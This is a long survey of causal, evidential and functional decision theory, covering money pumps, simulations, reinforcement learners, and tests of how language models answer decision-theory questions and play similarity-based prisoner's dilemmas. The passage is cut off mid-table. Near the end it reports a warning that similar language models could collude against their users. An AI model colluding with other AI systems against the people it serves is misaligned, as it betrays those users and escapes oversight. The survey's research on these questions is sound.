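A Dutch book is a series of deals that an agent accepts even though they guarantee it a loss. It is called a money pump if the agent pays its way through a sequence of choices. Here the problem comes from following CDT on Tuesday, since an agent that followed EDT on Monday and knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

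Whether CDT recommends itself in this test depends on the same timetable. If a CDT agent could change its rule on Saturday, before the seller's prediction, it would install one that buys nothing, because the seller would leave empty any box the agent could be predicted to buy. On Monday, with the prediction already made, CDT again values some box at 50 cents or more, so a successor built then would still buy.

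### Unpredictable buyers and divided selves

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a real CDT agent well enough. If she is right 60% of the time, she can lower the amount she puts in a box from $3 to $2.25. A CDT buyer still expects to gain at least 12.5 cents from at least one box, but buyers lose 10 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people by studying their past moves. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost. A deterministic computer program is easier to exploit than a person, because a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

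If the seller has filled one box, a buyer who picks between the two by tossing an unpredictable coin gains 50 cents on average. But standard CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin, and permits it only when the two boxes look equally good. A CDT agent that settles ties by taking the first box still loses money. The seller could also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause the buyer to lose the whole dollar, so a CDT agent goes back to choosing a box predictably.

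Another response is to let CDT recommend only ratifiable acts, those that still look best once chosen. None of the three options is ratifiable, because choosing either box makes the other look better, and choosing to buy nothing makes both look full. Schwarz assumes that an agent should then remain undecided, in a state where no option looks better than its present indecision. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, it works like an unpredictable coin flip. If she can, being undecided between the boxes is worth −$0.25, and buying some box looks better than that, so no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz admits he isn't sure what to say about problems of this kind.

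In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow proposes a larger change. Like CDT, his theory gives no weight to what an act reveals about how good the world already is, but it does give weight to what the act reveals about how much good it will do. Suppose Death correctly foresees 90% of trips to Damascus and only 60% of trips to Aleppo. Neither choice is ratifiable, but a traveller can expect her choice to do less harm if she goes to Aleppo, so Gallow's theory recommends going there. The theory doesn't clearly help with the boxes. A buyer expects to be 25 cents worse off than if she had bought nothing, but someone who buys nothing expects to have missed a gain of at least $1.25. The theory therefore again favours buying one box over buying none.

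Imprecise probabilities do help, because the buyer could then judge each purchase as an infra-Bayesian agent would, by the worst of several probability distributions. If the first box is probably empty under one distribution and the second is probably empty under another, the buyer would buy neither. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this as one way to repair CDT without giving up two-boxing.

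Monday's fee requires a different defence. Schwarz supplies one in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on a case of Ahmed's called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if an almost perfect predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. The combined winnings are:

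| Choices | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends one-boxing and then betting "accurate". Yet two-boxing and betting "inaccurate" would pay $50 more in either column, so CDT recommends a sequence of acts that is certain to do worse than another. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have been better off if both had cooperated, but neither could make that happen alone. By the same reasoning, the buyer on Monday can't make itself refuse on Tuesday, so it can only choose between losing 20 cents and letting its later self lose 25.

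Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that an agent's advice to itself may change when something important happens in between. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can no longer causally influence the box once the forecast is made. In the transparent version, once the agent has looked inside, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. But nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain why the buyer now wants a box. The buyer changes its mind only because it treats a choice differently once the choice is its own.

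A CDT agent could avoid the fee by following the policy it would have bound itself to on Monday, since refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents. But it would still buy a box in the original one-stage offer, and the starting point for such policies can be arbitrary. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it plays Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policies start from the agent's first decision, one-boxing is right because the peppermint decision comes before the scan. Without that decision, the agent's first decision would come after the scan, and two-boxing would be right.

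Judging plans can also cost an agent money. In another of Schwarz's cases, *A plan you shouldn't follow*, one door leads to $7. A second door leads to two closed boxes, and a psychologist has put $10 in the one she thinks the agent would take. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the money and uses CDT to choose a plan, it values a plan to take either box at $5, so it chooses the plan to collect $7. An agent that uses CDT to choose only the door expects that it will later take whichever box the psychologist filled, so it goes through the second door and gets $10.

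### A matching pump against EDT

EDT agents also pay to avoid their own later choices, as they did in Wells's game with the light and before the baseball bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer list XOR blackmail among the cases where EDT's advice changes over time, and it can be used to construct a case much like Monday's fee.

An EDT homeowner will pay $1,000 if the letter about termites comes, although she can work out beforehand that this policy costs her $990 more on average than refusing. Suppose a locksmith offers to block all letters for $500. She accepts, because her expected loss falls from $10,990 to $10,500. Blocking the letters doesn't change whether she has termites, so either way she ends up $500 poorer than someone who lets the letters come and refuses to pay.

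| | CDT and the two boxes | EDT and the termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| Later choice | Buys a box | Pays $1,000 |
| Average cost of that choice, seen in advance | $0.25 | $990 |
| Fee paid to avoid the choice | $0.20 | $500 |
| Fee paid by someone who refuses both times | $0 | $0 |

Defenders of EDT can point out that the letter, unlike the arrival of Tuesday, gives the homeowner evidence about her termites that she lacked when she met the locksmith. This answers the complaint that her preferences change for no reason, but she still loses the $500. Conitzer has also constructed a Dutch book against EDT agents in a case based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which involves memory loss.

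### Whose expectation shows the loss

The expected loss of $0.25 in the Adversarial Offer is conditional on buying. A causal decision theorist can deny that it should guide someone who hasn't yet bought, just as she denies that the two-boxer's expected $11,000 is a reason to take one box. By her calculation, the buyer expects to gain until the moment of purchase.

This reply is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. Among 1,000 two-boxers, everyone would have been $1,000 poorer after taking one box, given what the predictor had already put there. The same comparison for 1,000 buyers, with the contents of the boxes held fixed, goes against them:

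| What the 1,000 buyers might have done | Average result |
|---|---|
| Bought the box they did buy | −$0.25 |
| Bought nothing | $0 |
| Bought the other box | At least $1.25 |

The buyers therefore did worse than if they had walked away, even on the comparison that causal decision theorists prefer. The remaining defence is that people who walk away also leave at least $1.25 behind on average, so people can expect to regret whichever option they choose. That is true, but those who walk away haven't paid the seller anything.

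CDT itself predicts the 25-cent loss on Monday, so Monday's fee doesn't depend on an evidential calculation. A causal decision theorist can, however, reject the comparison with refusing both offers, since the agent on Monday can't choose that pair of acts. An EDT homeowner can say the same about keeping her letterbox open and refusing the letter.

The verdict on Schwarz's version of CDT in Newcomb Insurance depends on whether we hold the forecast fixed or compare average payoffs. With the forecast fixed, the acts it recommends, taking one box and betting "accurate", look bad because another plan pays $50 more whichever forecast was made. But against a nearly perfect predictor, agents that follow the recommendation will average about $125, while agents that follow the other plan will lose about $25 on average. Someone who objects to CDT in Newcomb Insurance because it does worse with the forecast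 fixed, and in the Adversarial Offer because of average losses, is using a different standard in each case.

Updateless agents have a similar problem. In counterfactual mugging, they hand over $100 after the coin lands tails, even though they could refuse. An honest predictor loses an average of $4,950 to each such agent, but a swindler who falsely convinces the agent that she has tossed a coin makes $100 every time.

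## What simulations and tests of AI systems measure

Most of the comparisons so far rest on calculation. Researchers have also run simulations in which agents with different decision rules compete, and have studied how learning algorithms and language models handle Newcomb-like problems. These experiments can reveal behaviour that nobody had worked out beforehand, but the experimenter still has to choose a performance measure that defines success.

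### An evolutionary contest

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations in which agents that earn more leave more copies. In the first experiment, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs for single games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. After every 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents and deletes another 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be deleted. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

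The population starts with equal numbers of defectors, cooperators and FDT agents. The defectors represent CDT agents, and the cooperators always cooperate. The FDT agents assume that another FDT agent with the same information will choose as they do. Topper left out EDT, citing its problems and its unpopularity.

Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. FDT agents work out that they should cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the expected winnings per game are:

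| | Against a CDT agent | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| CDT agent | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

CDT agents do slightly better against the first two types, since they never cooperate by mistake. FDT agents lead overall only because they do much better against one another.

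This lead was enough for FDT to take over the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents, but an accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to take over eventually. They also took over when CDT agents greatly outnumbered them at the start, though only if some agents kept changing type at random. While FDT agents are too rare to risk cooperating, they get the same payoffs as CDT agents, so selection doesn't help them. The random changes add FDT agents until cooperating gives them a higher payoff than defecting.

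The simulation ranks rules by their followers' average winnings in a world where agents can partly read each other's type and often meet copies of themselves. A designer who expects those conditions can use the result directly. But the result doesn't show that FDT's reasoning is better than other ways of getting agents to cooperate with their own type. An EDT agent, or a simple program that cooperates with anyone who seems to run the same program, would have earned just as much in the FDT agents' place.

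Agents in the simulation also spread by earning more than their rivals, even if everyone ends up earning less. A population of cooperators would earn 7 a game, while a population of FDT agents earns 6.7 because they sometimes misread each other and defect. A company supplying every agent would therefore do slightly better with cooperators, even though they die out in the simulation.

In a second experiment, 3,000 agents play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes against a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The large prize is 10,000 and the small one is 1,000. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents average 1,100, so FDT spreads very quickly. Topper would rather settle the dispute about transparent boxes this way than by philosophical argument. But the program bases each forecast on the agent's current rule, and two-boxers already agree that a one-boxing rule earns more when forecasts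 are made that way.

In Topper's last game, each agent names a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to two-thirds of the average. At the start, a third of the agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. The CDT agents ignore one another when they predict the average, so they guess 23.68. The FDT agents take all the agents into account and guess 21.05, which is the right answer if the random guesses average 50. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

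That result reflects how Topper programmed the CDT agents, since CDT doesn't require agents to ignore others like themselves. If the CDT agents had predicted each other's guesses correctly, both groups would have guessed 20 and earned the same. Topper concedes that the CDT agents in this game are rather shallow.

### Learning when the environment reacts

A reinforcement learner can start without a decision theory. It tries different actions and comes to prefer those that have brought the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what such learners do when the environment responds to their policy as well as their individual actions.

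Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, without other drivers knowing which. A trial like this will probably favour careful driving, because it prevents accidents and adds little to travel time. But once many cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The trial measured the effect of a day's careful driving while the cars' reputation stayed the same, so it couldn't measure the effect of always driving carefully.

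In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability of taking one box and fills the opaque box with that same probability. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The average rewards are:

| Probability of taking one box | Reward when it takes one | Reward when it takes both | Reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
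| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under every policy, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps a running average for each act will therefore take both boxes more often, and the opaque box will then be full less often. The learner ends up with 5 a round, although it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

This is an instance of a general limitation that Bell and colleagues proved. A learner that correctly estimates the value of each act can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose acts still look best while the learner follows it. A learner that stops experimenting too soon can still get stuck on one-boxing, because it never learns that taking both boxes would bring more.

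In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. One common kind of learner nearly always picks the act with the best record and occasionally tries another at random. Because it can't settle on an even mixture, it never settles on any policy. Another kind gives every act some probability, with more for acts that look better, and gradually concentrates on the best. In a variant where the traveller should go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, this second kind reliably found the right mixture if it narrowed its choices slowly enough.

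Even this second kind seems to fail at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities, a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 10. In test runs, both kinds of learner kept moving between the three acts, though Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that they always would. The only ratifiable policy mixes the three acts equally, which loses an average of 3 points a round. Always playing rock would lose nothing, because the opponent would always play rock too. But a learner that always played rock would find that paper beats it and switch.

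Bell and colleagues call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected reward as a whole, so they use the policy measure. The learner compares acts while the environment responds to its current policy, which favours two-boxing for the same reason that external regret does. Its failure to take one box shows that common learning methods don't maximise the value of the policy. A defender of CDT could call the same run a success, because the learner correctly found that two-boxing brings 5 more.

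If the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, including the learner's experiments, one-boxing can have the higher average payoff, and the same learner will then choose it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) tested basic learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, the learners came to choose the act with the highest expected reward. The researchers concluded that the choice depends most on what the designer rewards and how.

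Bell and colleagues consider their own predictor more realistic for AI. A program's choices can be random for practical purposes even if someone with its source code knows the probabilities it uses.

A learner can also come to take one box if it evaluates policies instead of individual acts. In earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite, algorithms that assign values directly to policies learn the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues also took one box after comparing policies. Two learners with the same history of rewards can therefore make opposite choices if one averages the rewards for each act and the other averages them for each policy.

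### When an overseer gives the score

Many AI agents learn from rewards given by an overseer who judges their actions. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory such an agent will appear to follow. The agent uses one decision theory to predict which act will get the best score, and the overseer may use another to calculate that score.

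Whether the overseer's decision theory affects the agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer counts the money afterwards and gives that amount as the score. Her theory makes no difference, because she has nothing left to estimate. The agent follows its own theory in trying to get the most money, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

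Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and knows only which act the agent chose. If she estimates its winnings by EDT's formula, she gives a score of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If she uses CDT's formula, two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing. In either case the agent's choice causes its score, and nothing else connects the two. CDT and EDT agents therefore agree on which act will score best, and both choose the act that the overseer's theory recommends.

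When the agent and the overseer follow different theories, the system behaves as follows:

| What the overseer judges | EDT agent, CDT overseer | CDT agent, EDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Follows EDT | Follows CDT |
| The act alone | Follows CDT | Follows EDT |

Suppose an overseer accepts CDT and sees only which boxes the agent took. She agrees that an agent that took one box has probably won a million, so EDT's formula gives the more accurate estimate of its winnings. But if she reports that estimate, she will encourage the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To encourage it to take both, she has to give a score that she knows is a poor estimate.

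Oesterheld therefore advises that a designer who wants the overseer's theory to govern should have the overseer give the score before she sees any results, though the less accurate scores may slow learning. If the overseer will judge both the act and its results, the designer should make sure that she and the agent follow the same theory.

The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation, and Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes the learning algorithms in current use. But the proof shows that a system's choices may reflect its overseer's decision theory instead of its own. A person who rates a written answer to a hypothetical Newcomb problem can judge only the answer, because no money is paid out. If such ratings helped train a language model, its preference for taking one box could come from the raters.

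### Skill and preference in language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can answer questions about decision theory. Its answers could show how well it understands the theories or which one it prefers. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez released a set of questions that tests the two separately.

The current version, DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of them test capability and have objectively correct answers. For example, someone who rejects CDT can still correctly answer a question about what it recommends. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. The question writers think a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%, because a second expert checked every answer. Epoch AI excludes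 the attitude questions from the score and separately records how often a model's answers to them agree with EDT.

The original researchers found that models that were better at this kind of reasoning also tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.7.

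Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker expert testimony for EDT than agreement among independent judges would be. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal check that its author calls simply an exploration, found the leading models unanimous for one-boxing. It suggests that the models may be repeating a view common among people who write about decision theory online. Skill hasn't settled the question among people either, since philosophers who can calculate what both theories recommend still disagree about which to follow.

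The attitude score can also mislead. In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about Anthropic's report on the model, Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the question set, examined the questions where the model's answers didn't fully agree with EDT. There were 17, excluding a group with a confounding factor. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of those questions, so the model wasn't choosing FDT over EDT on them. In one of the 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of abstaining, although Cooper thinks that FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking.

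The confounded questions accounted for another 16 answers. In one, an AI assistant notices that a learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who prefers EDT could also think no warning is necessary. Cooper believes that Anthropic's figures included such questions, which would make the model look less favourable to EDT than it is.

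### Do similar models cooperate?

A model may recommend one choice in a questionnaire and make a different one in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level of similarity.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models cooperated more as the similarity score rose. They always defected at 0%, and each reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score from 0% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but defected again at higher scores.

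The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated for their own benefit. A second language model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It often found appeals to the player's own payoff but seldom to the total for both players. The share of reasoning that relied on the idea that similar players will choose alike rose with the score, reaching as much as 96%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect.

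Kundu and colleagues describe the cooperative pattern with a simple model. A player who considers switching strategies assumes the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise not change. If b is 0, this gives the standard analysis, in which both defect. If b is 1, each player chooses the strategy that is best if both use it. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome once b exceeds 1/2. They offer the model as a description of behaviour and doubt they can settle whether such reasoning is rational, since causal decision theorists would reject it.

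Even an evidential decision theorist should cooperate only if the score is good evidence of what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models whether the score came from a test of moral judgement, a personality questionnaire or a source as uninformative as a comparison of random coin tosses. The source made little difference to most of the models' choices. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that similar coin tosses were uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. In the earlier test, three models had cooperated after being told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Such cooperation can look like EDT, but EDT doesn't recommend cooperating on the basis of an uninformative score.

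The experimenters then calculated real similarity scores and had the models play one another. On a scale where universal defection averages 1 and universal cooperation averages 2, the results depended on how they measured similarity:

| Basis of the similarity score | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Agreement between answers to difficult academic questions | 1.02 |
| Models' own ratings of each other's answers and reasoning on those questions | 1.62 |
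| Agreement between answers to moral questions | 1.73 |
| Models' own ratings of each other's reasoning on a personality test | 1.80 |

The first two rows use the same set of questions. The models often answered differently but still judged each other to be similar, and they cooperated much more when they received those judgements as scores. Their average payoff was also higher with these scores, even though the scores were less accurate.

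These averages show how well the whole group does. Someone who owned only GPT 5.4 mini would still want it to defect, although that lowers the average. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents could collude against their users, who might then prefer the scores that led the models to defect.

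## Whether a measure can avoid presupposing a theory

The ranking of decision theories depends on what their results are compared with. In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed way to tell, even for a single problem, whether one theory does better than another. He suspects that finding a measure is "decision theory-complete", a play on the computer science term for a problem whose solution would solve every other problem in its class. Settling on a measure would then probably be as hard as settling on a theory, and anyone who had done one could easily do the other.

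### From scores to suppositions

One can reconstruct the argument from three premises:

1. A score for a decision theory states what would happen if agents followed it.
2. Working out what would happen requires a supposition rule, which determines what else changes when the scorer supposes that an agent acts differently or has a different decision rule.
3. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about which supposition rule to use.

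If all three are true, nobody can choose a measure without favouring a decision theory. The same worry comes up in the discussion under *Splitting Decision Theories*, where one reader proposes a program that would rank theories by how well agents fulfil their goals on problems where the theories disagree. Another replies that one step seems to require specifying a decision theory first.

A scorer who uses only records of what did happen, without asking what would happen, can still presuppose a theory without noticing. Suppose she averages the past winnings of everyone who chose each act and recommends the act with the highest average. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that learns this way ends up following EDT, because the average winnings of people who chose an act are an estimate of the expected winnings conditional on choosing it.

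The learners that Bell and colleagues studied are no exception, although they averaged past rewards and took both boxes. A single choice gave no evidence about what was in the opaque box, so EDT would have taken both boxes too.

Some reasons for preferring a theory don't involve a score. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says one advantage of EDT is that it needs only probabilities, which we understand much better than causal influence. Bertrand Russell thought the word "cause" so misleading that philosophers should drop it. Oesterheld's argument doesn't affect these reasons, because it concerns only performance.

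A computer simulation also needs a supposition rule. The programmer can install each decision rule, run the program and record the winnings, but must also specify what the predictor reads and when. Topper, for example, based each forecast on the agent's current rule.

Training code can also contain a supposition rule. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a game in which two copies of a language model each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The scoring rule grades each play in a group by its average result against the others, all made by the same model. If five plays out of ten are cooperative, a cooperative play meets four cooperators and five defectors and scores about −0.11, while a defecting play meets five cooperators and four defectors and scores about 1.11. Defecting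 gets the better grade no matter how many of the others cooperate, even though a group that always cooperates earns 1 point per play and a group that always defects earns nothing. The grade holds the other plays fixed, as CDT would, so training on such games would be expected to move a model towards CDT, as happened with the model Kimi.

Another candidate for a neutral standard is what someone who knew all the facts would recommend. Objective consequentialism, the view that one ought to do whatever would in fact have the best results, seems to provide this standard, but a defender of EDT has no reason to accept it as neutral. Schwarz points out that it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It does so because it evaluates acts by what they would bring about, given all the facts, including what is already in the box.

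Complete knowledge causes a different problem for conditioning. A designer who is certain which rule she will install gives every other rule a probability of zero, so she can't calculate what to expect given that she installs one of them. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) concludes that such reasoning becomes nonsensical for anyone with perfect knowledge of the system that makes the decision. To use conditioning as a measure, the scorer must be at least slightly unsure what she or the agent will do.

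The theories do disagree about supposition rules, but evidence can still eliminate some rules. One critic of FDT imagines a "genetic decision theory", whose followers choose as if their choice determined what everyone with the same genes does. It recommends cooperating with an identical twin, and two twins who both follow it will do better than two who follow CDT. The critic argues that we shouldn't adopt an absurd idea of what an agent is just because it gets good results in one problem. A reader replies that the idea is wrong for a simpler reason, since identical twins sometimes choose differently. If twins made the same choice only 60% of the time, an agent that always expected its twin to match it would make false forecasts, and anyone could discover this by observing what twins choose.

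More observations wouldn't settle the disagreement between CDT, EDT and FDT over Newcomb's problem. Followers of all three can agree that 99% of one-boxers find a million and that the agent's act doesn't change what is in the box. They disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice.

It is harder than Oesterheld suggests to work out someone's theory from their measure. The scorer needs a supposition rule for whatever she varies, which may be the agent's decision rule instead of its act. A designer who accepts CDT will use CDT's supposition rule to score installing a decision rule. If she does this before the forecast, she will find that a one-boxing rule earns more. Her measure presupposes a theory about how *she* should choose, but it doesn't rank that theory first for the agent.

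### A trial with 1,000 people

One defender of FDT rejects Oesterheld's claim, arguing that the utilities in the twin prisoner's dilemma are a perfectly clear measure of performance. But the utilities only measure how good each outcome is, and CDT and FDT use the same ones. CDT compares outcomes with the twin's act held fixed, while FDT compares only the outcomes in which both twins act alike. The utilities don't determine which comparison to use.

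The same writer proposes testing EDT on XOR blackmail with 1,000 real people, 500 of whom have termites. He expects the trial to show easily that EDT gives the wrong advice. The choice of problem makes sense, because success in Newcomb's problem would not single out FDT. *EDT and the Ostrich* notes that FDT and cohesive decision theory both agree with EDT there.

His proposal leaves open how many people follow each policy. Suppose half of each group would pay on receiving the letter and half would refuse. The letter goes only to people for whom exactly one thing is true, that they have termites or that they would pay. The results are:

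| | People | Letters | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay, termites | 250 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Would pay, no termites | 250 | 250 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse, termites | 250 | 250 | $1,000,000 |
| Would refuse, no termites | 250 | 0 | $0 |

The organisers must now decide whom to count. If they count all 1,000 people, payers lose $500,500 on average and refusers $500,000, so refusing wins by $500. If they count only the 500 people who received a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, so paying wins by $999,000. If they instead ask how each recipient would have fared with the same house and a different response, refusing wins by $1,000.

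The defender of FDT presumably wants to count everyone, including people who received no letter. A designer choosing a policy before any letter arrives should agree with him, and EDT also recommends committing to refuse at that stage. The dispute is about what a recipient should do. A defender of EDT will say that people who received no letter are in a different situation from the recipient. The trial can't show that she is wrong to leave them out, but it can show how much worse the whole group does when she does so.

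The same decision arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor chooses who may play. Suppose it predicts perfectly and lets every two-boxer play, but only one in 10,000 one-boxers. Among players, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. But the average over everyone who might have played is $100 for one-boxers and still $1,000 for two-boxers. Someone who counts everyone in the termite trial should therefore favour two-boxing here, and the defender of FDT does so when another reader puts the case to him. EDT recommends one-boxing, because anyone who has to choose knows that the predictor let her play.

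### What each measure takes for granted

Most of the measures can be matched to a theory once the assumption behind the comparison is explicit:

| Measure | What it favours | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value on the news of the act | EDT | The scorer conditions on the act |
| Expected value of the act's effects | CDT | The scorer holds earlier facts fixed |
| Average winnings of a theory's followers | EDT and FDT over CDT in Newcomb's problem; CDT over EDT in Wells's game | Followers of different theories face the same problem |
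| Gain over the other option in the same circumstances | CDT | What is in the box is part of the circumstances |
| Installing a rule before the forecast | One-boxing rules, including EDT and FDT | The forecast responds to the installed rule |
| Installing a rule after the forecast | Two-boxing rules, including CDT | The forecast can no longer respond |
| Value of a whole policy in advance | Updateless choice | Possibilities that the agent later rules out still count |
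| Results on "fair" problems | FDT | Forecasts vary with the agent's procedure, but genes don't |
| External regret | Two-boxing in repeated Newcomb | The predictor would have done the same whatever the agent did |
| Policy regret | One-boxing in repeated Newcomb | The predictor would have responded to a different policy |
| Choosing itself when it could change | Updateless choice | The agent keeps using its starting beliefs |
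| Losses in the Adversarial Offer | EDT and FDT over CDT | Walking away is the right comparison |
| Spread through a population | Rules that cooperate with their own kind | Agents can partly read one another's rules |

The table supports Oesterheld insofar as every measure needs an assumption that supporters of some theory would reject. But the two rows about installing a rule use the same causal supposition and favour opposite behaviour, because the predictor can respond to the rule in only one of them. Whether it can respond is a factual question that two designers who accept different theories could investigate together, and the answer might settle their disagreement.

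Some people draw the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about which theory is better, a view discussed in *Decision Theory Anti-realism*. It is more useful for a designer to know when the choice between supposition rules makes no difference.

### When rival designers agree

Suppose one designer scores decision rules by conditioning and another scores them by intervening. Let d be the installed rule, U the agent's winnings, and w a full description of the background facts, meaning everything that can affect the winnings but doesn't depend on which rule the designer installs. The first designer's score is

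E(U | d) = Σ P(w | d) × E(U | d, w),

and the second designer's score is

E(U(d)) = Σ P(w) × E(U | d, w).

The two designers differ only in the weights they use. The first uses the probability of the background facts given that she installs d, and the second uses their unconditional probability. The weights are equal if learning which rule a designer installed gives no information about the background facts. This holds if nothing that affects the outcome also influences which rule the designer installs. Picking the rule by lottery would guarantee this. In Sjölander's model, by contrast, a person's education could influence both her theory and the forecast.

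Agreement about the score doesn't settle which rule is best in Newcomb's problem, because the answer also depends on when the designer installs the rule. If she installs it before a predictor that is right 99% of the time examines the agent, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000 on both scores. If she installs it afterwards, and nothing influences both her choice and the forecast, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 on both, because her choice neither causes the forecast nor provides evidence about it.

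The designers must also calculate their scores before they discard any cases. A lottery could assign the policies in the termite trial, so that payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites. Among people who receive the letter, however, no payer has termites and every refuser does. Scoring only the recipients would bring back the correlation that the lottery removed, and the two designers would disagree again.

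Schwarz reports another condition for agreement, which Lewis noticed. Given any single hypothesis about what each option would bring about, an option's causal and evidential values are plausibly the same. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are "the opaque box is full whatever I do" and "the opaque box is empty whatever I do", and under either one both theories recommend taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box only because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true and its choice is evidence about that. So two designers can disagree only if they are unsure how the outcome depends on their choice and the choice would be evidence about how it does.

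Designers might avoid disagreement by not treating their own choices as evidence about the past. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz mentions philosophers who think deliberating people should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. A designer who did this would give the background facts the same weights whichever rule she considered, so she would get the same score by conditioning as by intervening. But she may have excellent evidence that her choice is not independent of the past.

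### Designers who think alike

Suppose two designers at different companies each build a player for the twin prisoner's dilemma. They can't communicate, and neither can read the other's code. But they had the same teachers, and in a long record of similar pairs, the two designers made the same choice 90% of the time.

If a designer conditions on her choice, building a cooperator is worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

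and building a defector is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

A designer should build a cooperator unless she treats her choice as an intervention, which holds the other player's behaviour fixed. In that case she should build a defector, for the same reason that a CDT agent defects against its twin.

The shared training breaks the condition for agreement, since it influences both which rule a designer installs and what her player will meet. Suppose 1,000 pairs have played, and half of the designers built cooperators. Both ways of scoring then describe the same record correctly:

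| | Actual average | Average if that designer alone had chosen differently |
|---|---|---|
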